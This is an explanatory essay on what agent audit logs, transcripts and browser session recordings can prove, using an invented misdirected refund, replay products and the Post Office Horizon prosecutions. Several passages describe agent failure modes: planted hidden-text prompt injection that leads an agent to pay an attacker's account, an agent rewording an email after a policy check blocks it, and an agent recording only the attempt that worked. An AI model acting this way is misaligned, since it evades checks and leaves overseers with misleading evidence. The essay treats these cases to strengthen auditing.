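# What audit logs and replay recordings can and cannot show about automated decisions

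## The records AI agents leave and the questions put to them

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment system. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and do office work, often over many steps with nobody watching. Most agents leave some record, such as a log, the full text of the run or a set of screenshots. Operators point to these records when asked who is accountable for an agent's actions, and lawmakers have begun to demand them. The EU's AI Act, for example, will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging. How much a record proves depends largely on which component produced it and what someone is trying to prove.

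### The records and their writers

A language model by itself only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the word for all the code that runs between one model call and the next. This code reads the model's request to use a tool, carries it out, puts the result into the next prompt and condenses the history when it grows too long. They describe the harness as where "audit evidence is produced or lost", because nearly everything an outsider later reads about a run has passed through it.

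An audit log is a time-ordered list of events that a system records as it runs and its operator keeps for others to check later. In an agent system, the harness usually writes this log. A transcript is the full text of a run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes the model's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results in the transcript. The model produces the outputs and the written reasoning (the text it generates before it acts, also called its chain of thought), the tools return the results, and the harness puts everything into one file.

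A screenshot is an image of the screen at one moment. For agents that operate ordinary software through its windows and buttons, screenshots are also the model's input. A session recording is a video or playable reconstruction of what appeared on the screen during the run, made by the harness or by separate recording software. Images need more care than text. A harness can often retrieve command output that it dropped from the prompt, but Shah and Kathrotia point out that nobody can retrieve an old screenshot once the interface has changed.

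Re-execution means running the system again on the recorded inputs, while playback only repeats what some component captured the first time. Anthropic notes that agents behave differently from one run to the next, so a re-execution can end in a different action.

By default, a harness may record much less than a full transcript. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can export traces of its work to a company's monitoring system. According to Anthropic's documentation, tracing is off by default. Once enabled, it omits the text of the user's prompts and the content of tool calls unless the operator chooses to include them, and it truncates content at 60 KB. Privacy and storage costs are sensible reasons for these defaults, but someone who opens a trace a year later may see that a tool ran and be unable to tell what it returned.

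In most systems, only the harness writes the record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three keep a log from which entries cannot be deleted, but the same software writes it. An investigator who wants a second account has to get it from other parties, such as a bank that records the transfers it makes or a mail server that records the messages it delivers.

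### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. Writers on AI have since adopted this definition, which is narrower than the word's use in political talk, where it often means little more than openness or good conduct. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can then question the actor and pass judgment. The actor may also face consequences, such as a fine or a resignation. Bovens includes this possibility in the definition because without it the actor is merely supplying information. Transparency is not enough either, since publishing a document does not oblige any particular forum to examine it.

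On this account, a log belongs to the first stage. It can inform a forum, but someone has to answer the forum's questions and bear the consequences. Opinions differ on who that is when an AI system acted. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the test to the AI itself and finds that people too often cannot question it, discuss its actions with it or sanction it. *No One to Blame* (2026) follows an earlier proposal that treats developers and users as the actors, who must justify the system's design, use and outcomes to regulators and other forums. The second approach is easier to apply to disputes over money or injury, because a company can pay damages and an employee can lose a job.

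In what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, several people contribute to what an organisation does, and outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what. A forum can hold responsible the organisation as a whole, its head, every member, or each person in proportion to their part. Bovens considers the last option the fairest, but the forum needs records to know what each person's part was.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that are often used interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and an auditor reaches it by establishing whether the system followed its policies and, where it did not, who or what is responsible. A system is auditable when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for that purpose. Auditing is reconstructing what happened from the evidence. The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be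 accountable without being auditable. Its notion of accountability is less demanding than Bovens's, since it is complete once the auditor has assigned responsibility, even if nobody has to explain anything. Auditability is therefore at most a precondition of accountability in Bovens's sense.

They divide auditability into five dimensions:

- *Action recoverability*: the record contains the relevant actions in enough detail to reconstruct them. A log that notes a database call without the query or the answer fails this test.
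- *Lifecycle coverage*: the record includes the phases around an action, such as retries, approvals and handovers. Suppose a policy check blocks an agent's first email and the agent sends a reworded one. If the record lacks the blocked attempt, the second email looks like an ordinary message.
- *Policy checkability*: a reader can decide from the record whether the agent obeyed a given rule.
- *Responsibility attribution*: the record preserves the chain from the user through the agent to the tool or service that acted.
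- *Evidence integrity*: something protects the record against later changes.

A check against a rule has three possible results here: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the question is undecidable from the record. Nian and colleagues prove that if a record lacks a field on which a rule depends, the rule stays undecidable no matter how many other events the record contains.

### A refund to the wrong customer

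In an invented example, a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. Customer 7741 asks for €240 back for order 58213, and the agent pays customer 7714 instead. A week later customer 7741 complains, and the shop opens the short log of the run.

| Line | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:07 | Request: refund of €240 for order 58213 |
| 2 | 14:02:11 | Record lookup: customer 7714 |
| 3 | 14:02:15 | Reason: "Item returned within 30 days. Policy allows a full refund." |
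| 4 | 14:02:29 | Approval: accepted, R. Adler |
| 5 | 14:02:30 | Payment call: €240 to customer 7714 |
| 6 | 14:02:32 | Confirmation: "Refund complete" |

This log is better than many. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of existing agent runs whose logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. But all six lines can be accurate without revealing the mistake. The log does not contain the number of the customer who placed the order, so no one can tell from it whether the agent followed the rule "pay only the customer who placed the order". The shop learned of the error because someone outside the system was missing €240.

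The request line is evidence that a message asking for this refund reached the harness at 14:02:07. It doesn't show who sent the message or what else the model received with it. The prompt would normally have included the shop's instructions and perhaps a shortened version of an earlier conversation. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the software that shortened an agent's history kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. Line 1 would look the same whether or not the prompt still included an instruction to compare the customer number with the order.

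The lookup line shows that the wrong customer number was already present before anyone approved anything, but it does not include the search terms or the full answer. The model may have swapped two digits, or the database may have returned two customers and the model picked the wrong one, or the database itself may have been wrong. Depending on the cause, responsibility could lie with different people, including the shop's engineers, the model's developer and whoever maintains the customer records.

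Line 3 shows that the model generated a particular sentence at a particular time. The sentence may be correct, since the item did come back within 30 days, but it is about the shop's returns policy, not the choice of payee, where the run went wrong. A sentence about the payee would have been more useful, though it would still have been the model's own text about itself. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how accurately such text reports what produced the action, and they cannot measure it from the text alone.

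The approval line contains a person's name, and a forum looking for someone to blame will probably start there. The line shows that the harness registered an acceptance under Adler's account, fourteen seconds after the written reason and one second before the payment. It doesn't show what was on Adler's screen. If the screen displayed only the amount and the reason, even a careful reader could not have caught the error. The line also doesn't show whether Adler did anything that afternoon. In Anthropic's documented log format for Claude Code, each permission entry has a decision, "accept" or "reject", and a separate field for its source, which can be a user, a configuration setting or an automated script. The shop's log has no source field, so a standing rule that Adler set up months earlier could have produced the same line.

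Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a similar constructed case. A firm states that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation under an employee's account, but the authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions, has no record of a permission covering that email. If the server's log is complete, the email contradicts the firm's statement. Zhao's only conclusion about the employee is that the interface logged a confirmation under that account. Even a complete set of records would not show what the employee understood or intended.

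The payment line is the log's best evidence of what the agent did, because it includes the amount and the payee, but it does not prove that the payment depended on the approval. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, replayed public workflows from n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, and compared what followed an Approve decision with what followed a Reject. In four of 59 comparable workflows the action went ahead after Reject, and in one of those the rejection branch wrote the status "Approved". If Adler's shop had used one of the faulty workflows, the payment would have gone through even if Adler had pressed Reject. The researchers also found the opposite fault in the agent framework CrewAI, which after certain pauses kept a record of the approval but never carried out the approved step. This left 336 of 672 approved actions undone in their tests.

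The value of a "Refund complete" message as evidence depends on who wrote it. A message returned by the payment provider is a second party's report that the transfer went through, while one composed by the model is just more of the agent's own text. Anthropic separates the transcript from the outcome for this reason. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Whoever wrote the refund message, it would be just as accurate if the money had gone to the wrong customer.

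### Three questions and two conditions

Someone who wants to hold a person or a company to account for the refund needs to know what the system did, why it did it, and whether a person saw and understood the action before it took effect.

Each question requires different evidence. The payment provider's books can confirm or correct the log's record of what was done. To learn why the agent chose the payee, an investigator would need at least the full prompt and the complete answer from the database, and might then run the agent again with one input changed. The question about Adler requires evidence of what the screen displayed, how many other requests were waiting, and whether Adler had the authority and the information to refuse. Timing matters here too, because a supervisor who reads the log the next morning may understand it perfectly but can no longer stop the payment. The five dimensions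 of Nian and colleagues mostly address what was done. They cover approvals as events, but not the approver's understanding or what produced the model's choice.

Any answer also depends on the record being complete and true. Zhao borrows the distinction from financial auditing, where "occurrence" means that the recorded events happened and "completeness" means that every event was recorded. If the refund run had produced a seventh event, a warning that two customers matched the search, and the harness had not saved it, the other six lines would look exactly as they do now.

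Such gaps occur in practice. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, unmodified and compared its records with a second log kept outside it. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the harness had rejected a reply from the model and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Across all the harnesses they tested, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. A reader could not tell from an individual record whether it was one of the 33.

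A hash chain links each log entry to the one before it, so that later edits can be detected. It does not ensure that the log is complete, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), which describes a system built on such chains, lists completeness as an explicit non-goal. A chain also does not ensure that the entries are true. When Dai and colleagues made a harness write false records as it ran, its chain passed verification in all 28 runs. Receipts from the services that an agent contacts help with both completeness and accuracy, but only for actions that reach a participating service. *Notarized Agents* (2026) acknowledges that an owner who finds no receipts cannot tell whether the agent did nothing or acted somewhere else.

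The refund log is useful evidence even though the shop produced it. Its payment line counts against the shop and gives an investigator the exact time, amount and account to look up at the payment provider. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) concludes that an audit built on self-reported logs is "a narrative, not evidence". This is too strong for the payment line but applies better to the approval line, which favours the shop and which no outside party can confirm.

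### The case for keeping logs

Without the six lines, the shop would know only that a customer was missing money. It could not tell whether an agent or an employee had made the payment, and nobody would ask what Adler saw, because nobody would know that Adler was involved. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale. In one scenario, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to know which version of the model was running that day, what instructions it had, and who approved its release. In many organisations that information is scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads. In another scenario, an assistant drafts clinical notes, and investigators want to know how often doctors accepted its drafts with hardly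 any edits. This suggests that logs could help with the question of human understanding. A single acceptance is little evidence of whether a doctor was paying attention, but thousands of them, nearly all without changes, would be a reason to doubt that anyone was reading the drafts.

Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to identify the fault that a coding agent had been working on. The models named it in 91%, 81% and 74% of runs when given the agent's record, but in 17% or fewer when given only the finished code. Shah and Kathrotia found that fuller records help further. They planted faults in 120 test runs and tried to trace each to the step where it began. They succeeded in 16.7% of cases with a log of tool calls alone, and in 98.3% with a log that also covered what entered and left the agent's prompt and memory. The second figure is probably higher than an ordinary operator would see,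 because they chose the kinds of faults that their scheme covers.

Recording adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report that a system that checks and records every tool call before it runs added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. Privacy is the harder objection, because a record detailed enough for an audit can contain a lot of personal data. They do not claim to have resolved the conflict with data-protection rules.

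Logs may also change how people act before anything goes wrong. Bovens observes that many actors anticipate a forum's negative judgement and adjust their policies beforehand, as a minister who expects questions in parliament may do. Adler might compare customer numbers more carefully if the shop checked a sample of approvals against its order database every month, and the engineers might add the customer number to the approval screen if they expected to have to explain why it was missing. But neither Adler nor the engineers would have much reason to take more care unless somebody read the log and could act on it.

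## Session recordings of browser agents: what the viewer sees and what the model received

Suppose the shop's refund agent had worked through the admin website, and a recorder had captured the session. An investigator could then watch the agent search for the customer, open a record and press the refund button, none of which the six-line log contains. Several companies that supply browsers for AI agents offer recordings like this. Many of their recorders store changes to the web page instead of filming the screen. They rebuild the picture later, and it can differ from what the model received.

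### What a recorder stores

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service for running agents on Amazon's cloud platform, AWS. It includes a browser that an agent controls remotely. The customer has to turn recording on when setting up the browser and choose where in its own storage to save the files. AWS's *Session Recording and Replay* lists five kinds of data. The right-hand column gives examples from the invented refund run.

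| Stored data | Example |
|---|---|
| Page changes | The search results with the customers they listed, and each later change to the page |
| User actions | A click on the row for customer 7714, with its time |
| Console output | An error message from the website's own code |
| Browser protocol events | A command that the automation software sent to the browser, with the result |
| Network events | The request that submitted the refund, and the status code of the server's reply |

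This is much more than the shop's log held. The search results alone might show whether the database had returned one customer or two.

The "user actions" may be the agent's or a person's, because AgentCore's live view lets a person take control of the browser from the agent and later give it back. AWS says the entries in this list have timestamps, methods and details, but mentions no field for who acted. To learn whether the agent or an employee clicked "Refund", an investigator might need a separate log of takeovers.

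### How a player rebuilds the session

A browser represents each page as a document object model (DOM), a tree of elements such as headings, text boxes and buttons. Grafana Labs' *How Session Replay works* explains the usual recording method, which Grafana sells as a tool for studying human visitors to websites. The recorder saves the whole tree once, at the start, and then saves only changes and interactions, such as a new line of text, a click or a scroll. The player loads the first tree into an empty page and applies the changes in order, so the viewer's browser redraws the page. Datadog's *Session Replay Troubleshooting* states that a replay "is not a video". AWS also stores batches of events, although its console labels the player a "Video Player".

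The redrawn page can lack things that were on the original. Datadog's player fetches fonts and images from the website at the time of viewing, when they may be gone or behind a login. If someone has replaced an image at the same address, the player would presumably load the new one. Several of these products rely on rrweb, an open-source recorder that by default does not store images, canvas elements (areas that a page's code draws directly, often for charts), or the contents of frames from other websites. Payment forms are often in such frames.

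Some gaps in a replay are deliberate. By default, rrweb masks only passwords, but Cloudflare's *Session recording*, which uses rrweb to record agents' browsers, masks every input field. A replay of the refund would therefore show the agent filling in the customer number, but not the number itself. Cloudflare separately records network requests, including the data sent where available, and that record might still contain the number.

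Recorders also leave out stretches of time. Grafana's recorder stops after a period without clicks, typing or other interaction and takes a new snapshot when interaction resumes. A warning that appeared and vanished during the gap could be missing from the recording. Grafana's customers can choose to record only a share of sessions, such as 10%. Cloudflare records a session only if the operator asks for it at the start, stops after two hours and deletes the recording after 30 days.

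True video avoids the problem of redrawing. Browserbase's *Session replay* explains that the browser company records video of each tab by default, so a chart drawn on a canvas should appear as it did at the time. The video does not contain the page's structure. If ten tabs are already recording, an eleventh gets no video. Browserbase keeps most recordings for up to 30 days, and after that its service returns "Replay not found", the same message as for a session that was never recorded.

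BrowserOS, a browser for AI agents that stores its records on the user's own computer, saves a screenshot for most steps and a full replay built from page events. The screenshots are easy to match to actions, and they don't depend on images that may later disappear from the web. But they only sample the session, so an error message that appears after one screenshot and closes before the next won't be in either.

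### What the model received

The harness determines what the model receives from a page. According to *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a study of browser security, agents perceive a page as text, as an image, or as both. An agent that works from images replies with the screen coordinates to click. For an agent that works from text, the harness numbers each element, and the model replies with something like "click [1582]". The text is often an accessibility tree, a compact outline that browsers produce for screen readers. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a field for entering a weight took more than 100 lines of page code but only a few lines of the outline.

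These versions can contain more or less than the viewer's picture. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that page code can contain text that the page hides from people. An agent may therefore act on words that no viewer of the replay can see. *Mind the Web* (2025) warns that agents relying only on the DOM may fail to understand images. If the shop's website displayed "possible duplicate customer" as a picture, such an agent could miss the warning, and a viewer would think the agent had ignored it.

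A correction by Richard Abrich, who works at OpenAdapt.AI, a company that builds software for checking agents, shows how easily people can mistake what is on the page for what the model received. The first version of *Screenshots Are Not State* (Abrich, 2026) reported that agents often saved the same record twice after a crash mid-task. One model did so in 10 of 16 runs and another in 11 of 16, while neither did with Abrich's checking software. But the harness had sent the unassisted agents only form controls and links, at most 55 of them, and none of the page's text, so they often couldn't see the record they had already saved. Abrich repeated the test with one of the models on 32 tasks, gave every agent the page text and a place for notes, and found no duplicates with or without the software. Abrich then withdrew the original claim. The new test changed six inputs at once, so it doesn't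 establish which of them mattered. A recording of the first test would have shown only agents that seemed to overlook a record on the page.

A recorded screenshot may also differ from the image the model received. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that worked from screenshots of a page 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. None of the 1,312 clicks in its first full run landed to the right of pixel 1,440 or below pixel 810. The service that hosted the model had been shrinking each screenshot to about three quarters of its width and height before the model received it. The model gave correct coordinates for the smaller picture, and the harness used them unchanged on the full-size page. In one case, the word "Movie" was at (287, 400) in the smaller picture, and the harness clicked at (285, 396) on the full-size page. It should have multiplied both of the model's coordinates by four thirds.

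A viewer of that session would have seen an agent clicking on empty space and probably blamed the model. The fault was in the harness, which matters when deciding whether the model's developer or the harness's builder is responsible. Han found the cause by comparing the model's coordinates with the executed clicks and then sending the model a test image with six markers at known positions. After the correction, the agent clicked within five pixels of three targets it had previously missed by 122 to 189 pixels. On 24 tasks, successes rose from 8 to 20, though that version of the agent also included other changes.

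Han's harness sent the model its earlier thoughts and actions as text, but only the five most recent screenshots. Someone who watches a replay from the beginning has therefore seen screenshots that the model no longer had when it made later choices.

A BrowserOS replay is a reconstruction of the page that the browser loaded, although BrowserOS tells its users that it is "the actual page the AI saw". To establish what the agent perceived, the record would have to include the exact prompt at each step, with any page text as the harness shortened it and any image at the size the model received. Without that, an investigator cannot tell whether the model misread the page or never received the relevant part. Even the exact prompt would not show which part of it led to the action.

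### Actions outside the recorded page

Much of an agent's work may never pass through the browser. In its November 2026 release notes for AgentCore, AWS lists built-in tools for reading files, retrieving web content and delegating work to subagents, which are agents that the first one starts. AgentCore agents can also connect to tools on remote servers. If the refund agent had called the payment provider directly, the browser recording would have shown a still page at the moment of payment, just as it would have if the agent had been waiting.

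*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains how to use logs and session files to reconstruct actions by an agent called OpenClaw that a screen recording would not show. Some scheduled jobs run in their own sessions and do not appear in the main transcript. Subagents also have separate transcripts, in which a message labelled as coming from the user may come from the agent that started them. An investigator who had only a screen recording would not know that these sessions existed.

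Outsiders often have only what the operator's interface displays. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared human workers with several agents. The researchers could store every action of one open-source system, but for two commercial products, ChatGPT and Manus, they had only a written explanation and a screenshot for each step. They inferred the actions from these and called the action names they assigned "our best guesses".

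Other actions happen on the screen but outside the page. In April 2026 AWS added mouse and keyboard control at the operating-system level, for things like print dialogs and system alerts. These dialogs and alerts are not part of the DOM, so page events alone cannot reproduce them. AgentCore can take a screenshot of the full desktop, but only if the agent's software requests it.

A screenshot may be more reliable than the action log. According to AWS's *Browser OS action*, the service returns "SUCCESS" but does nothing when software asks it to press a key it doesn't recognise. It also skips characters outside the basic English set when typing, so "Müller" would arrive as "Mller". A log of the replies would look normal, but a screenshot could show the misspelt name. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes a harness that confirms when it has delivered a desktop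 action as asked. The harness also returns a new screenshot of the window, because delivering an action doesn't mean that it achieved what the model intended.

### A confirmation page and the state behind it

A recording of the refund might end on a page that reads "Refund complete". Like the same message in the log, the page does not prove that the payment provider moved the money.

Abrich makes the point formally. Let Y be 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, let O be a screenshot, and let S be what is visible in the open window. When the deciding fact lies elsewhere, such as in a closed folder or a database, I(Y; O | S) = 0. This means that the screenshot adds no information about success for someone who already knows what the window displays. A checker that uses only the screenshot is therefore as likely to accept a failed run with that window as a successful one. The confirmation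 page is still strong evidence of a transfer if 98% of such pages follow a real one, but nobody can identify the other 2% by studying the screenshot more closely.

Abrich also trained a small vision model to judge desktop runs from their first and last screens and tested it on 160 runs in four programs that were new to it. About 45% of the silent failures (runs in which the agent reported success but had failed) still went undetected. Abrich attributes these to errors in files, mail folders and settings that were not visible on the screen. A larger model might read screens better, but it still could not check the contents of a folder that nobody opened.

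Visible evidence can also make a successful run look like a failure. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a checker that inspects the live machine after an agent has finished. In one case, a user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two other checking methods passed the run, but the app's media store showed the extra clips. In another case, the agent queued items for playback in the right order. Both of the other methods marked that run as a failure, and only the app's database could confirm that the agent had done the job.

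### Where visual replay is strong

BrowserOS promises that users can "see exactly what happened". This is close to true for the order of steps in a recorded tab. The user can check which page came first, what the agent clicked and what the page displayed next, without relying on the agent's summary. A complete sequence is far better than a final screen. In one *VeriCUA* recording, an agent using a phone had to choose a park. Its answer read well and two of three automated judges accepted it, but a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park.

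*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) supports this on a larger scale. It notes that a failure may be visible in only one screenshot from a long run. The researchers built an automated judge that uses screenshots from the whole run and includes several other improvements. It passed between 1% and 8% of failed runs, while earlier judges passed more than 30%. These judges assessed whether the agent had completed its task, not why it acted as it did.

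A replay can also help expose prompt injection, in which someone plants text on a page to give an agent new instructions. If the text is visible, a viewer may see the agent open the page and then abandon its task. If the text is hidden, video is of little use, but stored page events may help. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a browser defence that looks for hidden text by comparing the page's structure with style properties such as opacity. An investigator could make the same comparison on a recording if the recorder kept the styles. Finding the text does not prove that the model received or obeyed it, but if the text contained an account number and the agent then paid that account, that would be strong evidence that it did.

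The word "exactly" overstates what even BrowserOS's own product records. The company says that it does not record canvas contents, cursor movements or the user's personal tabs, and that it masks passwords. These are reasonable privacy choices, as is keeping every file in a folder on the user's computer, where the user can delete a session by deleting its files. But this means that a user who has to answer for the agent also controls the evidence.

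### Recordings that the agent starts and stops

Warp, a company that makes coding tools, lets its agents operate a desktop inside an isolated computer and film the result. Warp's *Testing with Computer Use and video recordings* calls the finished video "concrete proof of the result". The agent starts recording, uses the program and stops recording. A request such as "verify the fix works" usually prompts it to record, even if the user doesn't ask for a video. Warp can then attach the video to the proposed code change for a reviewer to watch. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, also has tools that let it start and stop a browser recording.

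Warp edits each recording before anyone sees it. It cuts the time the agent spent thinking, waiting for the network or idle, and keeps the parts around the agent's interactions. It adds ripples where the agent clicked and labels for the keys it pressed. Where the agent typed text, the label reads only "typing…", to avoid exposing private data. A recording lasts at most ten minutes, and Warp discards it if someone cancels the conversation while it is running. An earlier version of the page said that Warp would upload the original recording if the editing failed, and that unedited recording would be better evidence than an edited one.

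The agent's control over when recording starts matters more than the editing. Suppose an agent attempts a repair three times, fails twice, and records only the third attempt. The video is genuine, but a reviewer can't tell from it that the first two attempts happened. The agent need not be trying to deceive anyone. If it was told to produce a demonstration, it has good reason to record when it expects the program to work. If people tend to cancel runs that are going badly, the surviving videos would also make the agent look more reliable than it is.

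Because of the cuts, a reviewer cannot tell from the finished video whether the program responded at once or hung for forty seconds, and an error message that appeared only during a wait may be gone. In the refund case, an edit like this could remove the entire pause before Adler's approval. The ripples and labels don't independently confirm the actions, because Warp's own software tracks the actions and adds the marks.

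How much omitted attempts matter depends on the claim. Warp says bug reports are one of the best uses of its recordings because "the recording either shows the bug or it doesn't". In one of its examples, pressing Ctrl+C should return the cursor to the prompt but doesn't. One recording of that failure is good evidence that the bug exists, no matter how many other attempts the agent left out, because the claim is only that it can happen. The reviewer would still need the build record to know which version of the program was running.

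A recording can show that a bug exists, but a recording in which the bug does not appear is much weaker evidence that someone has fixed it. The agent may have missed a step or chosen to show the one attempt that worked. The recording would be stronger evidence if the harness recorded every run from the start, regardless of what the agent decided, and kept the uncut file with the edited one so that a reviewer could count the failed attempts.

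## The Post Office Horizon case: when the record itself is wrong

The recordings of browser agents mislead mainly by leaving things out, but a record can also contain wrong amounts. For more than a decade, the British Post Office used such records to prosecute people who ran its branches. The records came from Horizon, a conventional accounting system with no AI. The case matters for AI logs because two courts later examined what Horizon recorded, who could change the data, and whether anyone had looked at the detailed records before bringing charges.

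### How a shortfall became a crime

Sub-postmasters run local post offices, often inside their own shops. From 2000 they had to use Horizon, a computer system that the technology company Fujitsu operated for the Post Office. Horizon recorded every transaction at the counter and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each trading period, which later lasted four or five weeks, the sub-postmaster compared that figure with the cash and stock in the branch. If the branch held less than Horizon's figure, the difference was called a shortfall.

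The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) describes how Horizon gave sub-postmasters no way to dispute a figure. They could phone a helpline, but the Post Office treated the amount as a debt anyway. A branch could not start a new trading period until the sub-postmaster had completed the accounts. Some paid with their own or borrowed money. Others declared cash they did not have so that the accounts would balance, and the Post Office then charged them with false accounting.

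The Post Office investigated and prosecuted these cases itself, although it was also the supposed victim. Its investigators asked Tracy Felstead, "can you demonstrate how you did not steal the money?" She was 19 when a court sentenced her to six months in a young offender institution. Josephine Hamilton pleaded guilty to 14 counts of false accounting, and the Post Office agreed not to pursue a theft charge if she repaid £36,644.89. Its own investigator had reported no evidence of theft, yet the Post Office refused any plea that blamed the computer.

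*The Post Office* (Guildhall Chambers, 2024) gives an estimate that the Post Office prosecuted 736 people between 2000 and 2014. In the first volume of the public inquiry's report (July 2025), its chair, the retired judge Wyn Williams, put the number of people convicted at about 1,000, including those prosecuted by other bodies. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it in April 2021 and more that July (Court of Appeal, 2021). In May 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of others by statute, and Scotland passed a similar law.

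The High Court judge Fraser (2019) had already examined Horizon's reliability in *Alan Bates and Others v Post Office Limited*, a civil claim by about 580 sub-postmasters. He found 25 bugs that could affect branch accounts, and evidence that 22 of them had done so with lasting effect. One, the Callendar Square bug, affected at least 30 branches. Fujitsu discovered it in 2005, but it had probably been there since 2000. In the cases where the Court of Appeal quashed convictions, it found no evidence of missing money apart from Horizon's own figures.

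### What the keystroke record could have shown

Post Office staff usually worked from management data, summaries they could open on their own screens. Fujitsu held much more detailed audit data, which included every keystroke at the counter. Its software wrote each item once, to a store that staff could read but were not supposed to change.

The difference mattered at the Lepton branch in October 2012, when the system reversed a customer's £76.09 phone bill payment and the Post Office billed the branch for that amount. The postmaster paid, but denied having reversed anything and brought in a forensic accountant. The management data attributed the reversal to the postmaster, but the Fujitsu engineer Gareth Jenkins found from the audit data that the postmaster had not made it.

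Fraser accepted that the Post Office did not need to retrieve audit data for every routine correction. But he saw no sensible reason to ignore it when the Post Office and a sub-postmaster disagreed about an account, especially in a criminal case. The management data was also easier to tamper with than the audit data. In 2011 the accounting firm Ernst & Young found that several users could alter reports the Post Office might rely on as evidence.

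The Post Office still often did not use the audit data. Its contract with Fujitsu limited how many requests it could make each year, and in 2009 its staff objected because of the cost when Seema Misra's lawyers asked for Horizon data. The Court of Appeal saw nothing to suggest that anyone had obtained audit data in Allison Henderson's case. In Hughie Thomas's case, the Post Office had a sample but checked it only for zero-value transactions. In Hamilton's case, it had the data on a disc, but nobody examined it for bugs or signs of theft.

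Even a complete keystroke record could not have settled every case, because it would not show how much cash was in the drawer. It could show that a sub-postmaster had typed one amount and Horizon had posted another, but an investigator with a list of known bugs would find such a mismatch much faster. Fujitsu kept such a list, the Known Error Log, along with reports on individual faults. Neither court knew of the Post Office disclosing the log or the reports in any case before the civil litigation.

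In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned it that Jenkins had known of at least two bugs and had left them out of his witness statements. Clarke also told the Post Office to collect all reports of Horizon faults in one place, and it began holding a weekly call to do this. Within weeks Clarke heard that someone had ordered staff to shred the minutes of one call.

### Entries that someone else could make

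The prosecutions assumed that an entry in a branch's accounts came from someone in the branch. The Post Office later accepted that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete branch data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Fraser found that if Fujitsu inserted a transaction, "this would look as though the [sub-postmaster] had done it".

People at the Post Office and Fujitsu understood the problem. In 2010 they discussed a bug that was affecting about 40 branches. One proposed fix was for Fujitsu to write a corrected value into each branch's accounts. A note prepared for the meeting warned that this could lead to questions about "tampering" and could have moral implications if the Post Office didn't tell the branches.

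Fujitsu recorded its own engineers' actions in much less detail than those of sub-postmasters. It did not log the use of privileged accounts, which could change the central database, until October 2009. Until 2015, those logs showed when an engineer had logged on and off, but not what they had done in between. The technical experts for both sides agreed that a system like Horizon should record every action taken with these accounts.

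This doesn't show that engineers caused many of the shortfalls. One correction tool's journal recorded 2,297 uses, only one of which changed transaction data. But engineers could also change data without that tool, and the experts said it was usually difficult to rule out a given change. A prosecutor who wanted to attribute an entry to a sub-postmaster might have looked for matching keystrokes in the audit data, because the name on the entry proved little by itself.

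### The presumption that the computer was working

During these prosecutions, English courts presumed that a computer had been working properly unless someone produced evidence that it had not, so a prosecutor could rely on a computer record without first proving that the system was sound. If the defence produced evidence of a fault, the prosecutor had to prove that the system had worked properly.

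Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 previously required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing the section. It argued that the section did little to address the main source of error, people typing in wrong data, and that a party often could not vouch for a computer that belonged to someone else. Parliament repealed the section with effect from 2000, the year Horizon reached the branches.

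The case for the presumption is practical. Courts deal with phone records and bank statements every day, and trials would be slower and more expensive if an engineer had to vouch for each one. Defendants could also delay sound prosecutions by demanding proof about machines that nobody seriously doubts. A defender of the presumption can also argue that the Post Office was at fault in the Horizon case, rather than the presumption. The presumption gives way to contrary evidence, and the Post Office had plenty. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions because the Post Office had failed in its existing legal duties to investigate and disclose.

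One weakness of this defence is that the accused had to find evidence of a fault, while the Post Office and Fujitsu held nearly all of it. A sub-postmaster saw only a total that looked wrong. Jacqueline McDonald had called a helpline 216 times about transactions and balancing, and her lawyers asked for disclosure several times, but the prosecution gave them nothing about problems with Horizon's reliability. She received an 18-month sentence. The Court of Appeal considered that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof.

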